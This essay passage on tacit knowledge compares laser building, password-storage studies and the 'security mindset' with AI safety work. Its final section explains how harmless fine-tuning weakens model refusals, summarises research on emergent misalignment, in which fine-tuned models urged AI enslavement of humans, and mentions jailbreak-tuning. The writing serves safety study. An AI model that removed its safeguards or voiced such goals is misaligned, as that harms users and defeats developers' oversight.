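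The leader of the Glasgow group said that they had learned patience most of all. Before, if several runs in one morning gave the same Q, they would have been tempted to accept it as the answer. Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a figure like that.

Success was possible without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian results, using tungsten wire. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only some of the 20-year delay. He also suggests an easy remedy: scientists could publish how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that each new sample now takes about seven. Safety guides could include similar information. If a guide mentioned that experienced testers usually needed 40 attempts to find a certain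 weakness, a novice who had found nothing after three would know to keep going.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from writing it down. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, stays unwritten because of how people deal with one another. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realize that the other person needs to be told. In principle, people can write all of it down, at least a bit at a time. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders had to learn in person was of this kind.

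Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collins thinks that people can in principle write this down as well. According to Polanyi's formula for balancing, a rider tipping over at angle α and speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody can ride a bicycle by doing this calculation, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. So a correct written account of a skill may still be useless to a human reader.

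Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among other people and sharing their sense of what is appropriate. A cyclist in heavy traffic has to know what drivers expect and when to catch their eye, and these customs differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins believes that nobody can put this kind of knowledge into words "as far as we can foresee". The Commoncog post questions whether doing so is impossible. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (Turner, 2013) argues that a social account of how people understand one another can explain the same facts without knowledge that belongs to a group.

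Most skilled work involves a mixture of these. In AI testing, a guide can easily warn readers about broken tools once somebody thinks to mention them. It is harder to write a rule for whether a chatbot's answer about drugs is dangerous or merely frank, because that depends partly on what people in a given place find acceptable. If Collins is right that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, better instructions could supply a good part of what was missing.

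Unwritten knowledge can disappear when the people who hold it leave. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, draw on the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, a later generation would have to rediscover part of the skill, even with the physics textbooks intact. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they estimated that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast. Designers told them that even very large computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. An AI company could lose expertise in the same way if the people who devised its safety tests left, and the loss would not be visible in its files.

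### From craft to product

Building a TEA laser in time stopped being a craft. Collins's sapphire study describes how difficult procedures become routine. Scientists come to understand the work better and can state what they used to do without noticing, and eventually somebody builds the method into "turnkey" equipment that a user only has to switch on.

Two Canadian firms were already making TEA lasers by the time Collins published his study, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (Maggs, 1976) describes a laser meant to combine everything builders had learned by 1974. Hobbyists now build a related type, the nitrogen laser, at home. Hackaday's *No doorknobs needed for this nitrogen laser build* (2020) covers one of these hobbyists, Les Wright, and tells its amateur readers that some of the parts need very low inductance,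 a property that expert builders had once overlooked.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that tacit knowledge permanently limits written procedures. With time and effort, people can put much of it into words, or build it into a product so that users never need it, as software firms have tried to do with security tools. But the laser builders had two advantages. The physics stayed the same, so a detail discovered in 1971 was still correct decades later, whereas AI models change quickly. The builders could also find out which details mattered, because a laser with a serious mistake did not work.

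### A laser shows whether it works

The beam from a working TEA laser can make concrete smoke, so a team whose wire was too long could see that its laser wasn't working, even if it had no idea why. It could change parts or call another laboratory until the beam appeared. Teams could succeed without understanding the device because any serious gap in the instructions would result in a laser that visibly failed.

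A safety test usually provides no such signal. When a team looks for a dangerous ability in a model and doesn't find it, either the model lacks the ability or the team tested badly, and the result is the same in both cases. Suppose 10 out of every 100 models have a certain dangerous ability. A careful team's test catches nine of the 10, a careless team's test catches two, and neither flags a safe model. The careful team passes 91 models, one of which is dangerous. The careless team passes 98, of which eight are dangerous. A model that the careless team passes is therefore about seven times as likely to be dangerous as one that the careful team passes, even though both have the same test result. If anything, the careless team's models seem safer because more of them pass.

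Testing an AI model is more like measuring the sapphire than building the laser. A badly hung crystal still gives a Q value, and it looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre crystal. The Glasgow group kept going because they trusted the Russians, who had reported a much higher value. A developer testing a new model often has no such figure to compare with, and may also be less keen to continue. In Glasgow, mistakes lowered the Q when the scientists wanted a high one. Mistakes in a test for dangerous abilities also tend to lower the score, but a company hoping to release its model wants a low score.

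Collins calls a more general form of this problem the "experimenters' regress". To know whether someone has done an experiment properly, you need to know what result it should give, but in a disputed case the experiment was supposed to settle that. The philosopher of science Allan Franklin has replied that scientists can calibrate their instruments by feeding in a signal they already understand and checking whether the instrument detects it, as Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*. Collins thinks this helps only if people agree that the artificial signal is enough like the real one. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argues that the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves, could have defended his case for longer by refusing to accept that electrical test pulses were a fair substitute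 for them.

AI developers can also calibrate their tests. A company could train a model to have a known dangerous ability and give it to its testers without telling them about it. If the testers miss the ability, the company learns that its test does not work, much as the physicists learned from a laser that would not fire. Even if the testers find it, somebody who understands the danger still has to judge whether a real one would be as easy to spot as the planted one.

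## Secure programming by developers without security training

Many programmers who write code that handles users' passwords have little security training. Like the laser builders, they often work from instructions that somebody else wrote, but they get no warning when they make a mistake. Customers can log in to a website that stores passwords as plain text just as easily as to one that protects them, so the mistake can go unnoticed until somebody steals the file. Some security specialists conclude that no list of rules can make up for not knowing how to think about security. Researchers have also watched programmers write this kind of code in experiments, and the results can help test that conclusion.

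### The security mindset

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes a habit of asking how things can be made to fail, whereas engineers usually ask how to make them work. The security specialist Bruce Schneier once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post the ants. Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone. Schneier thought this habit far harder to teach than cryptography, but praised a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. One student there had collected a car from a dealership by giving only a surname, and wondered who else could have done the same.

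Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, built on Schneier's idea in two fictional dialogues. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional explains that the mindset has two parts: "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, and a deeper skill, which means looking for the assumptions a defence depends on and trying to remove them.

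In Coral's example, an ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read a file of passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. They might even encrypt that key and hide another. But an attacker who can read the whole disk can probably read seven keys as easily as one. The deeper solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The computer never needs to store the password itself, so the defence no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

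Anyone can now look up this solution, and Yudkowsky accepts that this helps. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says a smart ordinary paranoid building a simple website could follow standard advice, use software that professionals have checked, and "not do too horribly". Coral is pessimistic about new kinds of system, for which nobody has worked out standard advice.

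Amber has invested in one of these, a company that plans to send drones around poor countries to buy and sell goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, isn't worried that people might trick the drones into handing over money, because nobody is going to program them to do that. Amber suggests appointing a security adviser. Coral replies that an adviser would have to win an argument every time safety required extra time or money, and would soon lose influence, so the project would need a founder with the skill. But Amber and the other investors lack the skill, so they would have trouble recognising it. They might well choose someone without it who speaks confidently and has a system that rejects 9,000 common passwords.

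Amber begs Coral to try anyway, since even raising the chance of a secure drone from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral answers that advice tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and some tactful tips make them five times better, they become 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success rises only from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. For a project with a 15% chance, the odds against are 85 to 15. The same fivefold improvement makes them 85 to 75, a chance of about 47%.

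By this argument, a checklist most helps teams that are already fairly competent. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion about Topaz depends almost entirely on the starting odds, which Yudkowsky invented for the story. If a typical untrained team starts with a 15% chance of success, the same arithmetic strongly supports giving it a checklist.

### From computer security to AI

Yudkowsky also wanted AI developers to think this way. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), written in 2017, lists "alignment mindset" as one of six things that a project building human-level AI would need. The others include trustworthy leadership, secrecy and enough resources. Listing the mindset separately implies that a rich, well-meaning and careful company could still fail because nobody there can see what is wrong with its safety plan. In a 2017 strategy summary, which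 a staff member quoted in the discussion under the document, MIRI asked developers to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that a system is safe. MIRI did not think any existing project met all its conditions.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky helped to create, offers a partial answer to the problem of recognising skill. An employer can ask a supposed expert which flaws they have found in other people's proposals, preferably in a field where they can prove that the flaw is real. An employer who couldn't find such a flaw may still be able to follow a demonstration of it. The article also repeats standard advice from cryptography, "Don't roll your own crypto", which tells programmers to use a published method. Programmers can follow that rule without understanding cryptography, and it protects them from mistakes they might make in designing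 their own method.

### What readers replied

One reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* asked why the drone company could not build an isolated copy of its system and pay anyone who managed to break it. Many software companies run such schemes, called bug bounties. Another reader answered that they often fail because companies refuse to pay for bugs that seem unimportant to the person in charge. Any manager will probably be convinced by a hacker who makes a drone hand over cash, but may not be by one who makes it crash in a strange way. So a company can pay hackers to find holes, but it still needs somebody who can tell which ones matter.

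A third reader described how a medical-equipment manufacturer acquired the skill. The company made one of its development managers the head of security. This person hired consultants, took courses and went to hackers' conferences, and after some years could judge the consultants' work and recruit real specialists. At another company the same approach produced capable people, who then left because they had too little influence. Both accounts are anonymous anecdotes, but if they are accurate, the first shows that people who start without the skill can learn to recognise it in others, although slowly, and the second supports the warning about powerless advisers.

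Another critic pointed to PayPal, which owed much of its success to fighting fraud even though its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem. Coral would presumably have dismissed the company. The same critic disputed Coral's claim that every part of a secure system has to be built robustly. The operating system Qubes runs programs in separate compartments, so a break-in to one need not expose the others. Most of the programs can then be ordinary software, as long as the part that isolates them is sound. But a defender of the dialogues noted that brilliant security people had led Qubes from the beginning. Both can be right, since a few experts who control the crucial part can protect many people who don't understand it.

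Some readers doubted that the security mindset is a rare talent. In a comment on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, one who had recently taken a security course reported that exam marks had a single peak, rather than separate peaks for people with and without the talent. This reader found lists of security principles useful for prompting ideas, and described an attack on a former employer's website that succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print command instead of the safe version. A routine search of the company's code for the standard command would have revealed the mistake without requiring rare talent, but nobody had run one.

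### When nobody mentions security

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) describes a study at the University of Bonn in which 20 computer science students had up to eight hours to write the registration page for a social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely and the other half only to make the page work. In each half, five students used Spring, a programming framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords, and five used a framework in which they had to write their own.

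The researchers scored each solution out of seven, with six points for matching good industry practice. To earn six, students had to hash each password with a salt, a random string that makes identical passwords produce different hashes, and use a deliberately slow hashing method so that a thief could not quickly test billions of guesses.

All ten students who were not asked for security scored zero. Of the ten who were asked for it, seven protected the passwords in some way and four reached six points. Three of those four used Spring's ready-made function.

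Knowing more about security did not reliably help. The students rated their own expertise between 8 and 23 on a scale from 4 to 28. The student with the lowest rating scored six using Spring's function, though their registration page didn't work. One of the two with the highest rating scored zero, because nobody had mentioned security. In a pilot, some students went back and protected the passwords after reading a questionnaire about password storage. They already knew how to do it but had not thought the task called for it.

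Students may take less care when the users are imaginary. Across this study and a larger follow-up, 15 of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely said they would have taken more care for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues therefore posed as a start-up that had lost its programmer and hired 43 freelancers online. They again asked roughly half of the freelancers for secure storage. If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, they wrote back to ask for something secure.

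Of the 21 freelancers who were asked at the outset, 13 used some form of hashing in their first version. Among those who were not asked, four out of 21 did, leaving out one person who suspected that the job was a study. A single sentence therefore made a large difference, and a client could write it without knowing anything about hashing.

Judging the result took more knowledge. Eight freelancers used Base64 to protect the passwords, but it only rewrites data in ordinary letters and digits, and anyone can undo it in a moment. One of them explained that the clear password was no longer visible. Six more used encryption that could be reversed with a key, and most of those keys contained the website's name. Another freelancer called the request "a piece of cake" and spent ten minutes adding MD5, a hash method that had been unsafe for storing passwords for years. The researchers deliberately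 accepted anything that looked scrambled, as a client with no security knowledge might. By the end, 29 of the 43 freelancers had hashed the passwords, but only 11 had reached six points.

Three freelancers stored passwords in plain text even though the original job description asked for security, which is an execution failure. Those who used Base64 mostly thought they had done what the client wanted. The instruction did not help them because storing passwords "securely" required a decision they did not know how to make. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a study of developers' reasons for their choices, also found people who stored passwords badly but believed they were following best practice.

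Practical experience may help more than the Bonn results suggest. Naiakshina and colleagues found no link between years of Java programming and security, but their sample was small. They cite an online experiment by Yasemin Acar and colleagues with 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, in which more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. But only 162 of the 307 participants stored passwords securely.

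### Copied code and safe defaults

In the two Bonn student studies, everyone who produced a secure solution had copied it, even though teachers often warn programmers not to copy code they don't understand. Sixteen of the freelancers had also clearly copied their password code. Seven of them had picked a modern, slow method, and the other nine an outdated or reversible one. Copying let people use the expertise of whoever wrote the original, but those without that expertise could not easily tell a good source from a bad one.

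Acar and colleagues tested how information sources affect code security in *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016). They asked 54 Android developers to complete four programming tasks that involved security. Some could use only Stack Overflow, a popular question-and-answer site, while others could use only Google's official documentation, only books, or any source they chose. Developers with Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those with the documentation or books, and only 17% of the Stack Overflow discussions that participants visited contained secure code. But the documentation group produced working code for fewer tasks, which helps explain why programmers with deadlines prefer Stack Overflow.

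A better-designed tool can leave programmers fewer decisions to get wrong. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar and colleagues had 256 Python programmers do encryption tasks with one of five code libraries. Libraries designed for simplicity kept people from choosing weak settings, but poor documentation and missing features still caused failures, for example when a library offered no safe way to store the key. In about a fifth of the tasks where the code worked, the programmer believed it was secure when it was not.

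The freelancers' choice of method shows the value of a good default. Of the 29 who hashed passwords, 12 used bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are designed for the purpose. Bcrypt adds a salt automatically, and PBKDF2 requires the programmer to supply one. All 12 solutions had a salt, although one used the same salt for every user. Only three of the 17 freelancers who used other hash methods added any salt. Understanding probably does not explain much of this difference, because programmers who used bcrypt did not need to know what a salt was.

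But they did have to choose bcrypt. Every password function the Bonn researchers found was opt-in, so it protected nobody until a programmer called it. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of web applications that nine professional teams built in a contest. It found that automatic security features prevented many vulnerabilities, but the teams hardly ever used the password protection that many of their frameworks offered. A framework cannot easily make that protection automatic, because software handles a password like any other text.

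A tool can also give security advice when a developer needs it. In an experiment by Peter Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, a programming library displayed a warning and advice when someone wrote insecure code, and 73% of those who saw it improved their code. Unlike a line in a manual, the warning reached people who had not been thinking about security.

### Passwords with a capital and a number

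Rules requiring a capital letter and a digit in new passwords stayed in use after the case for them no longer held. They are meant to make passwords harder to guess by increasing the number of possibilities, and they would be harmless if people chose characters at random. In practice, people capitalise the first letter of a familiar word and add a number or an exclamation mark at the end, so attackers try those variations early. The rules allow "Password1!" but reject a long string of random lower-case words, even though the string is harder to guess.

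The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to spread rules requiring capitals and non-letters in passwords. Its 2004 guidance credited passwords created under such rules with extra strength, although its main author, Bill Burr, had very little data on the passwords people chose. In 2010, Matt Weir and colleagues tested NIST's strength estimates against millions of leaked passwords and found that the estimates poorly predicted how well passwords resisted attack. NIST reversed its advice in 2017, advising organisations not to require mixtures of character types and instead to reject passwords known to be common or stolen. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that he regretted much of the original advice.

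NIST's current version, from 2025, turns the recommendation into a prohibition. Organisations that follow the standard must not impose composition rules or require regular password changes without evidence of a breach. A password that is the only protection on an account must have at least 15 characters.

In 2022, Kevin Lee and colleagues at Princeton University examined 120 of the most popular English-language websites and found that 45% still required passwords to contain particular types of character. Three-quarters did not block the most common passwords, although NIST had been asking sites to do so since 2017. A site's staff could see that many other sites had the same character rule, but unless they knew what it was for, they had little reason to check whether it worked.

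Coral, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats password rules such as requiring a digit as proof that a company has nobody competent in security. She thinks sites should measure how unpredictable a password is. A reader objected that this is harder than it sounds, because a site sees only the password and cannot know whether "aaaaaaaaaa" came from a lazy user or a random generator. Checking for a digit, by contrast, takes one line of code. NIST advises checking each new password against a list of common or stolen ones, which is a practical compromise because experts can maintain the list and the website's programmers only have to use it.

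Advice about storing passwords can also go out of date. PBKDF2 is slow because it repeats a calculation, and it needs more repetitions as computers get faster. The Bonn researchers accepted 1,000 repetitions in 2017 because NIST had once recommended that number, although NIST's newer draft called for 10,000. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, now recommends 600,000 for a common version of PBKDF2. The maintainers of a library can raise its default for everyone who installs the update, but they can't change a number that a developer copied from a web page in 2012.

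### Asking an AI assistant for secure code

Programmers now get much of their code from AI assistants, which can follow security instructions themselves. Mark Vero and colleagues used *BaxBench* (2025), a set of 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application, to test whether such instructions help. They checked whether each program worked and then attacked it. On average, they could break into about half of the working programs. A general reminder to write secure code made more of the programs secure, but tended to reduce the number that worked. As in the Bonn experiments, asking for secure code helped but did not guarantee it.

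Instructions helped less in a test built from real software projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Songwen Zhao et al., 2025) used 200 feature requests that human programmers had previously implemented with security holes. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the requests did not solve the problem. The tasks were chosen because people had got them wrong, so the figures exaggerate the danger of ordinary requests, and newer models may do better.

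An assistant could still help an untrained programmer by pointing out a danger they had not thought of, as the warning in Gorski's experiment did. But a programmer who can't tell Base64 from a hash is like the start-up with its freelancers. They can ask for secure code, but then have to trust the answer or get somebody else to test it.

### What a tool can take over

A tool can replace a programmer's understanding when experts already know the hazard and the same remedy suits nearly everyone. For example, a library can salt passwords for every programmer who uses it, because none of them needs to decide whether their own website is an exception. A company can go further and block any release that contains an unsafe print command, which protects its customers even if the engineers find the block annoying and never learn the reason for it. AI developers can build similar safeguards, such as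 an automated check on what their training rewards.

Security tools work less well when the programmer has to recognise that they apply. A library cannot detect that a column labelled "notes" contains patients' diagnoses, or that a feature for sharing photographs also reveals where people live, so somebody has to notice this before the available protections can help. Asking every team to list its sensitive data would catch some of these cases, but teams would leave out data they didn't realise an attacker might want.

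Someone also has to maintain the built-in expertise. When the standard number of repetitions rises or researchers break a hash method, the library's maintainers have to understand why that matters. They are a much smaller group than the library's users, which is the main attraction of the approach, but their mistakes can affect all the users at once.

For a system like the merchant drones, there may be no tool to install yet. Its builders can reuse existing protections for payments and communications, but they have to work out for themselves how someone could cheat a trading drone. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest in such cases, and the password experiments do little to weaken it because they tested people on a problem that experts had already solved. Even a ready-made protection can be lost if somebody changes the product without knowing that it is there. For example, an AI model can lose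 its safeguards when another team trains it further.

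## Teams that adapt models made by others

A start-up can turn a free model into a homework tutor without knowing how the model learned to refuse dangerous requests. Training it on a few thousand examples of good tutoring may weaken those refusals, and the staff may not notice because the tutor still explains fractions well.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset of requests paired with good answers. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more likely. Fine-tuning takes little money or skill. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune one of its smaller models on 14,624 examples through a web page.

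A model's original developer trains it to refuse some requests, using examples and ratings of its answers. Teams that adapt the model train it in much the same way, so they can undo what the developer trained it to do. If all the new examples show the model answering, none of them reinforce refusal.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's free Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests and answers. Before and after the training, they sent each model 330 requests that the companies' own policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Training on Alpaca raised the share of replies that scored a 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo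 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect, raising the shares to 23.9% and 12.1%.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama with the settings that Meta officially recommended, so a developer who followed the instructions exactly would have seen the same loss of safety. That makes the loss a design failure. Training more aggressively than Meta advised generally made it worse, so the instructions limited the loss but did not prevent it.

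Researchers are still working out why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *DataShield* (2026) argues that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but has become more compliant in general. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning damages the mechanism that triggers a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but can be restored. Fraser and colleagues had a model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those answers. It became much less harmful than when it was trained on the answers people had written, so the new content seems to cause most of the damage, rather than the training process. They also cite Luxi He and colleagues, who found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tend to do the most harm, though few people checking a dataset for danger would think to look for these.

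### Whether newer models still lose their refusals

Later studies confirm the effect but show that it varies a great deal. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. The same research group at Canada's National Research Council then tested four small models with five datasets. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report that safety usually got worse early in training and then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, and the smallest was less safe. The fourth, from the Chinese Qwen family, gave harmful answers to 27% of harmful questions before training on school mathematics and 8.5% afterward.

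*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a Llama model became substantially less safe after the same kind of mathematics training, though the Canadian group had found little change in that model. Differences in the tests could explain this disagreement. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested that model after mathematics training, it looked much safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

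How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards also depends on the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that existing harmless datasets weakened the safeguards of recent Llama and Qwen models only modestly, while a harmless dataset they built for the purpose weakened them far more. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take spoken input, fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. Researchers chose or built the most damaging datasets for that purpose, so the results are a poor guide to what a typical start-up should expect. But they show that a team cannot establish that its data are safe just by checking for harmful content.

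Most of this research uses small models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders know less about fine-tuning services, in which a company keeps the weights and trains a private copy on the customer's data. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, the tuned model was less harmful than the original. The service's log listed a safety evaluation, so OpenAI had apparently added protections since Qi's experiment, but the researchers could not see what these were or which had worked.

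### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects and saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

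A checklist written before this discovery would probably have missed the problem. It might have included removing abusive or illegal text from the training data, but that would have left the faulty code in place. It might also have included checking that the model still refused dangerous requests, but Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from ones that simply comply with such requests. The problem appeared when their models answered innocent questions.

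The hazard is even harder to put in a checklist because it depends on more than the code. In the same study, training on the same insecure code did not cause the broader change when the requests explained that the code was for a computer-security class. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. However, every example in the harmful dataset was bad. A company that trains a model on its own old software probably faces a smaller risk, because normally only some of that code would be faulty.

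Further training may not fully reverse such a change. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that was trained on a narrow set of images and then asked about an unrelated picture. The model described a skydiving scene that was not there, and an automated judge gave the reply a misalignment score of 95. After more training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped description, which scored 55. This is a single example. Inventing a scene is also not obviously a sign of bad values, so the first score may reflect the judge's scoring as much as the model's misalignment.

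### What downstream developers do about safety

Downstream developers mostly know that AI can cause harm. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a version of the developer study described earlier, draws on 18 interviews, 86 survey responses and 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. In the survey, 97% of developers rated the content of fine-tuning data a very or extremely important safety concern.

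The teams' safety practice was weakest at the start of a project, when a team chooses a model and works out what could go wrong. Only five of the 18 interviewees described looking into a model's safety and reliability beforehand. Three described examining the datasets' contents, and three described working out who would use the product and what might be sensitive for those people. Fourteen mentioned testing, but some only tried a few random questions. The survey had no questions about the early steps, so this finding depends on what a small group of interviewees happened to mention.

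Of the practices the survey covered, developers were least likely to collect users' feedback about safety or to keep clear documentation. Written rules varied with the size of the employer. An interviewee at a large company had to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team relied on a verbal agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office.

The incident reports suggest that developers may be worrying about the wrong things. About 31% of the incidents involved people relying too heavily on a system or using it for something it was not meant for, such as automating layoffs without human oversight. The surveyed developers rated this the least important of eight concerns. But the incidents came from other companies' products, so they cannot show that these developers' habits caused harm.

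High awareness also did not mean understanding the hazard. Interviewees who worried about fine-tuning data were concerned about biased, offensive or private material. A developer could remove all of it and still weaken the model's refusals by training on the rest. Software would not necessarily help. *DataShield* notes that standard filters for toxic text miss the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals.

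### Fitting a general checklist to a product

Research on fairness checklists suggests that the checklist Gao and colleagues recommend would still leave developers a lot of work. Fairness checklists help a team find ways its system might treat some groups of people worse than others. For example, a hiring tool might favour applicants from one group.

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers started with interviews and drafted a list from existing checklists. In workshops, practitioners then marked which items would be easy or hard to carry out and suggested changes. The researchers revised the list after each of two rounds. The final version covers six stages of a product's life, from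 the first idea to changes after launch.

The fairness checklist has few items that someone could simply confirm, unlike a surgical team's list. Teams using it "scrutinize" their plans for possible harm and define their own standard of fairness. The researchers deliberately set no pass marks, and one participant had warned that a required number would be easy to game "without making things more fair". Others feared that teams would fill in the list as a formality. But many welcomed a formal process, because anyone who raised a fairness problem without one risked looking like a troublemaker. The list could make it easier for a junior engineer to speak up, as the Michigan programme did for nurses.

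Leaving the standard open shifts work to the team. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations to adapt the list to their own products. The practitioners had to decide which items applied, add legal requirements such as medical privacy, and fit everything into their existing schedules and software. They also had to turn the list's questions into tasks. One practitioner liked an item about who would gain or lose power from the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?"

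Several team members doubted that their colleagues had the training to answer the checklist's questions, and many did not know who should decide whether an item was complete. One wanted a specialist to review the finished checklist and point out what the team had missed. A general checklist therefore reduced the need for expertise less than its readers might have hoped.

People also learned from adapting the list. One participant thought the main benefit of going through such lists a few times was greater awareness, rather than the completed form. A team that receives a ready-made version saves time but may lose this benefit. The study relied on interviews, and only three participants had used this list before, so many described what they expected to happen. Neither study measured whether the list made any product fairer.

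The checklist is harder to use for teams that fine-tune someone else's model. It starts with the first idea for a system and the choice of training data, but the original developer has already made many of those decisions. The team has to work out which items are still its responsibility, often without knowing what data the model was trained on.

### Three ways to protect a fine-tuned model

Written guidance is the cheapest remedy, but researchers do not seem to have tested whether it helps teams preserve a model's refusals. They have tested some steps it might recommend, such as mixing examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of the most harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 refusal examples added to the dataset, the rate was 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

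Teams can also use SafeLoRA, which compares the new training with the changes made by the original safety training and corrects parts that diverge too far. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it made both of their Llama models safer but less accurate, by as much as nine percentage points on science questions. With the same science data, it made the larger Qwen model both less accurate and more harmful. Advice to always use SafeLoRA would therefore be wrong for some teams, and they would find this out only by testing.

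A team can run an automatic safety test after fine-tuning without having to predict which data will do damage. Software can send the same harmful requests to the original and fine-tuned models, then block the release if the fine-tuned one does worse. But the score can be misleading because it depends partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random starting point. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%, so the same training could pass or fail a test whose limit fell between those figures.

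The automated judge can also be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions until it answered nearly every prompt, including requests for dangerous help, with a single letter. Its measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49% because the judge labelled many of these letters unsafe. Anyone who read a few replies would have seen that the model was broken rather than dangerous, but an engineer who saw only the score might have spent weeks trying to restore refusals.

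Better procedures can deal with some of this. A team can repeat the test, use several sets of questions, and check that the replies make sense before scoring them. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing lost safeguards, uses several benchmarks because results from a single one are unreliable. But a standard set of harmful requests would not reveal that a tutor for children had started giving frank advice meant for adults, and it could miss emergent misalignment.

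The original developer can instead keep control by offering fine-tuning only as a service. It can then inspect the customer's data, add refusal examples, test the fine-tuned model and monitor how people use it. OpenAI flagged Fraser's account for political campaigning, almost certainly because the researchers' safety test included requests for political messages. Customers get these protections even if they don't know about them, much as programmers who use bcrypt get a salt because it adds one automatically.

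GPT-4o-mini's improved score is the best evidence that a provider's protections work for well-meaning customers, though it comes from one model and a few datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its refusals through a provider's fine-tuning service in 2023, so using such a service does not by itself keep a model safe. The protections also did not stop deliberate misuse at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). The provider also has to look at customers' data, which a hospital or bank may not allow, and it knows less than its customers about the finished product.

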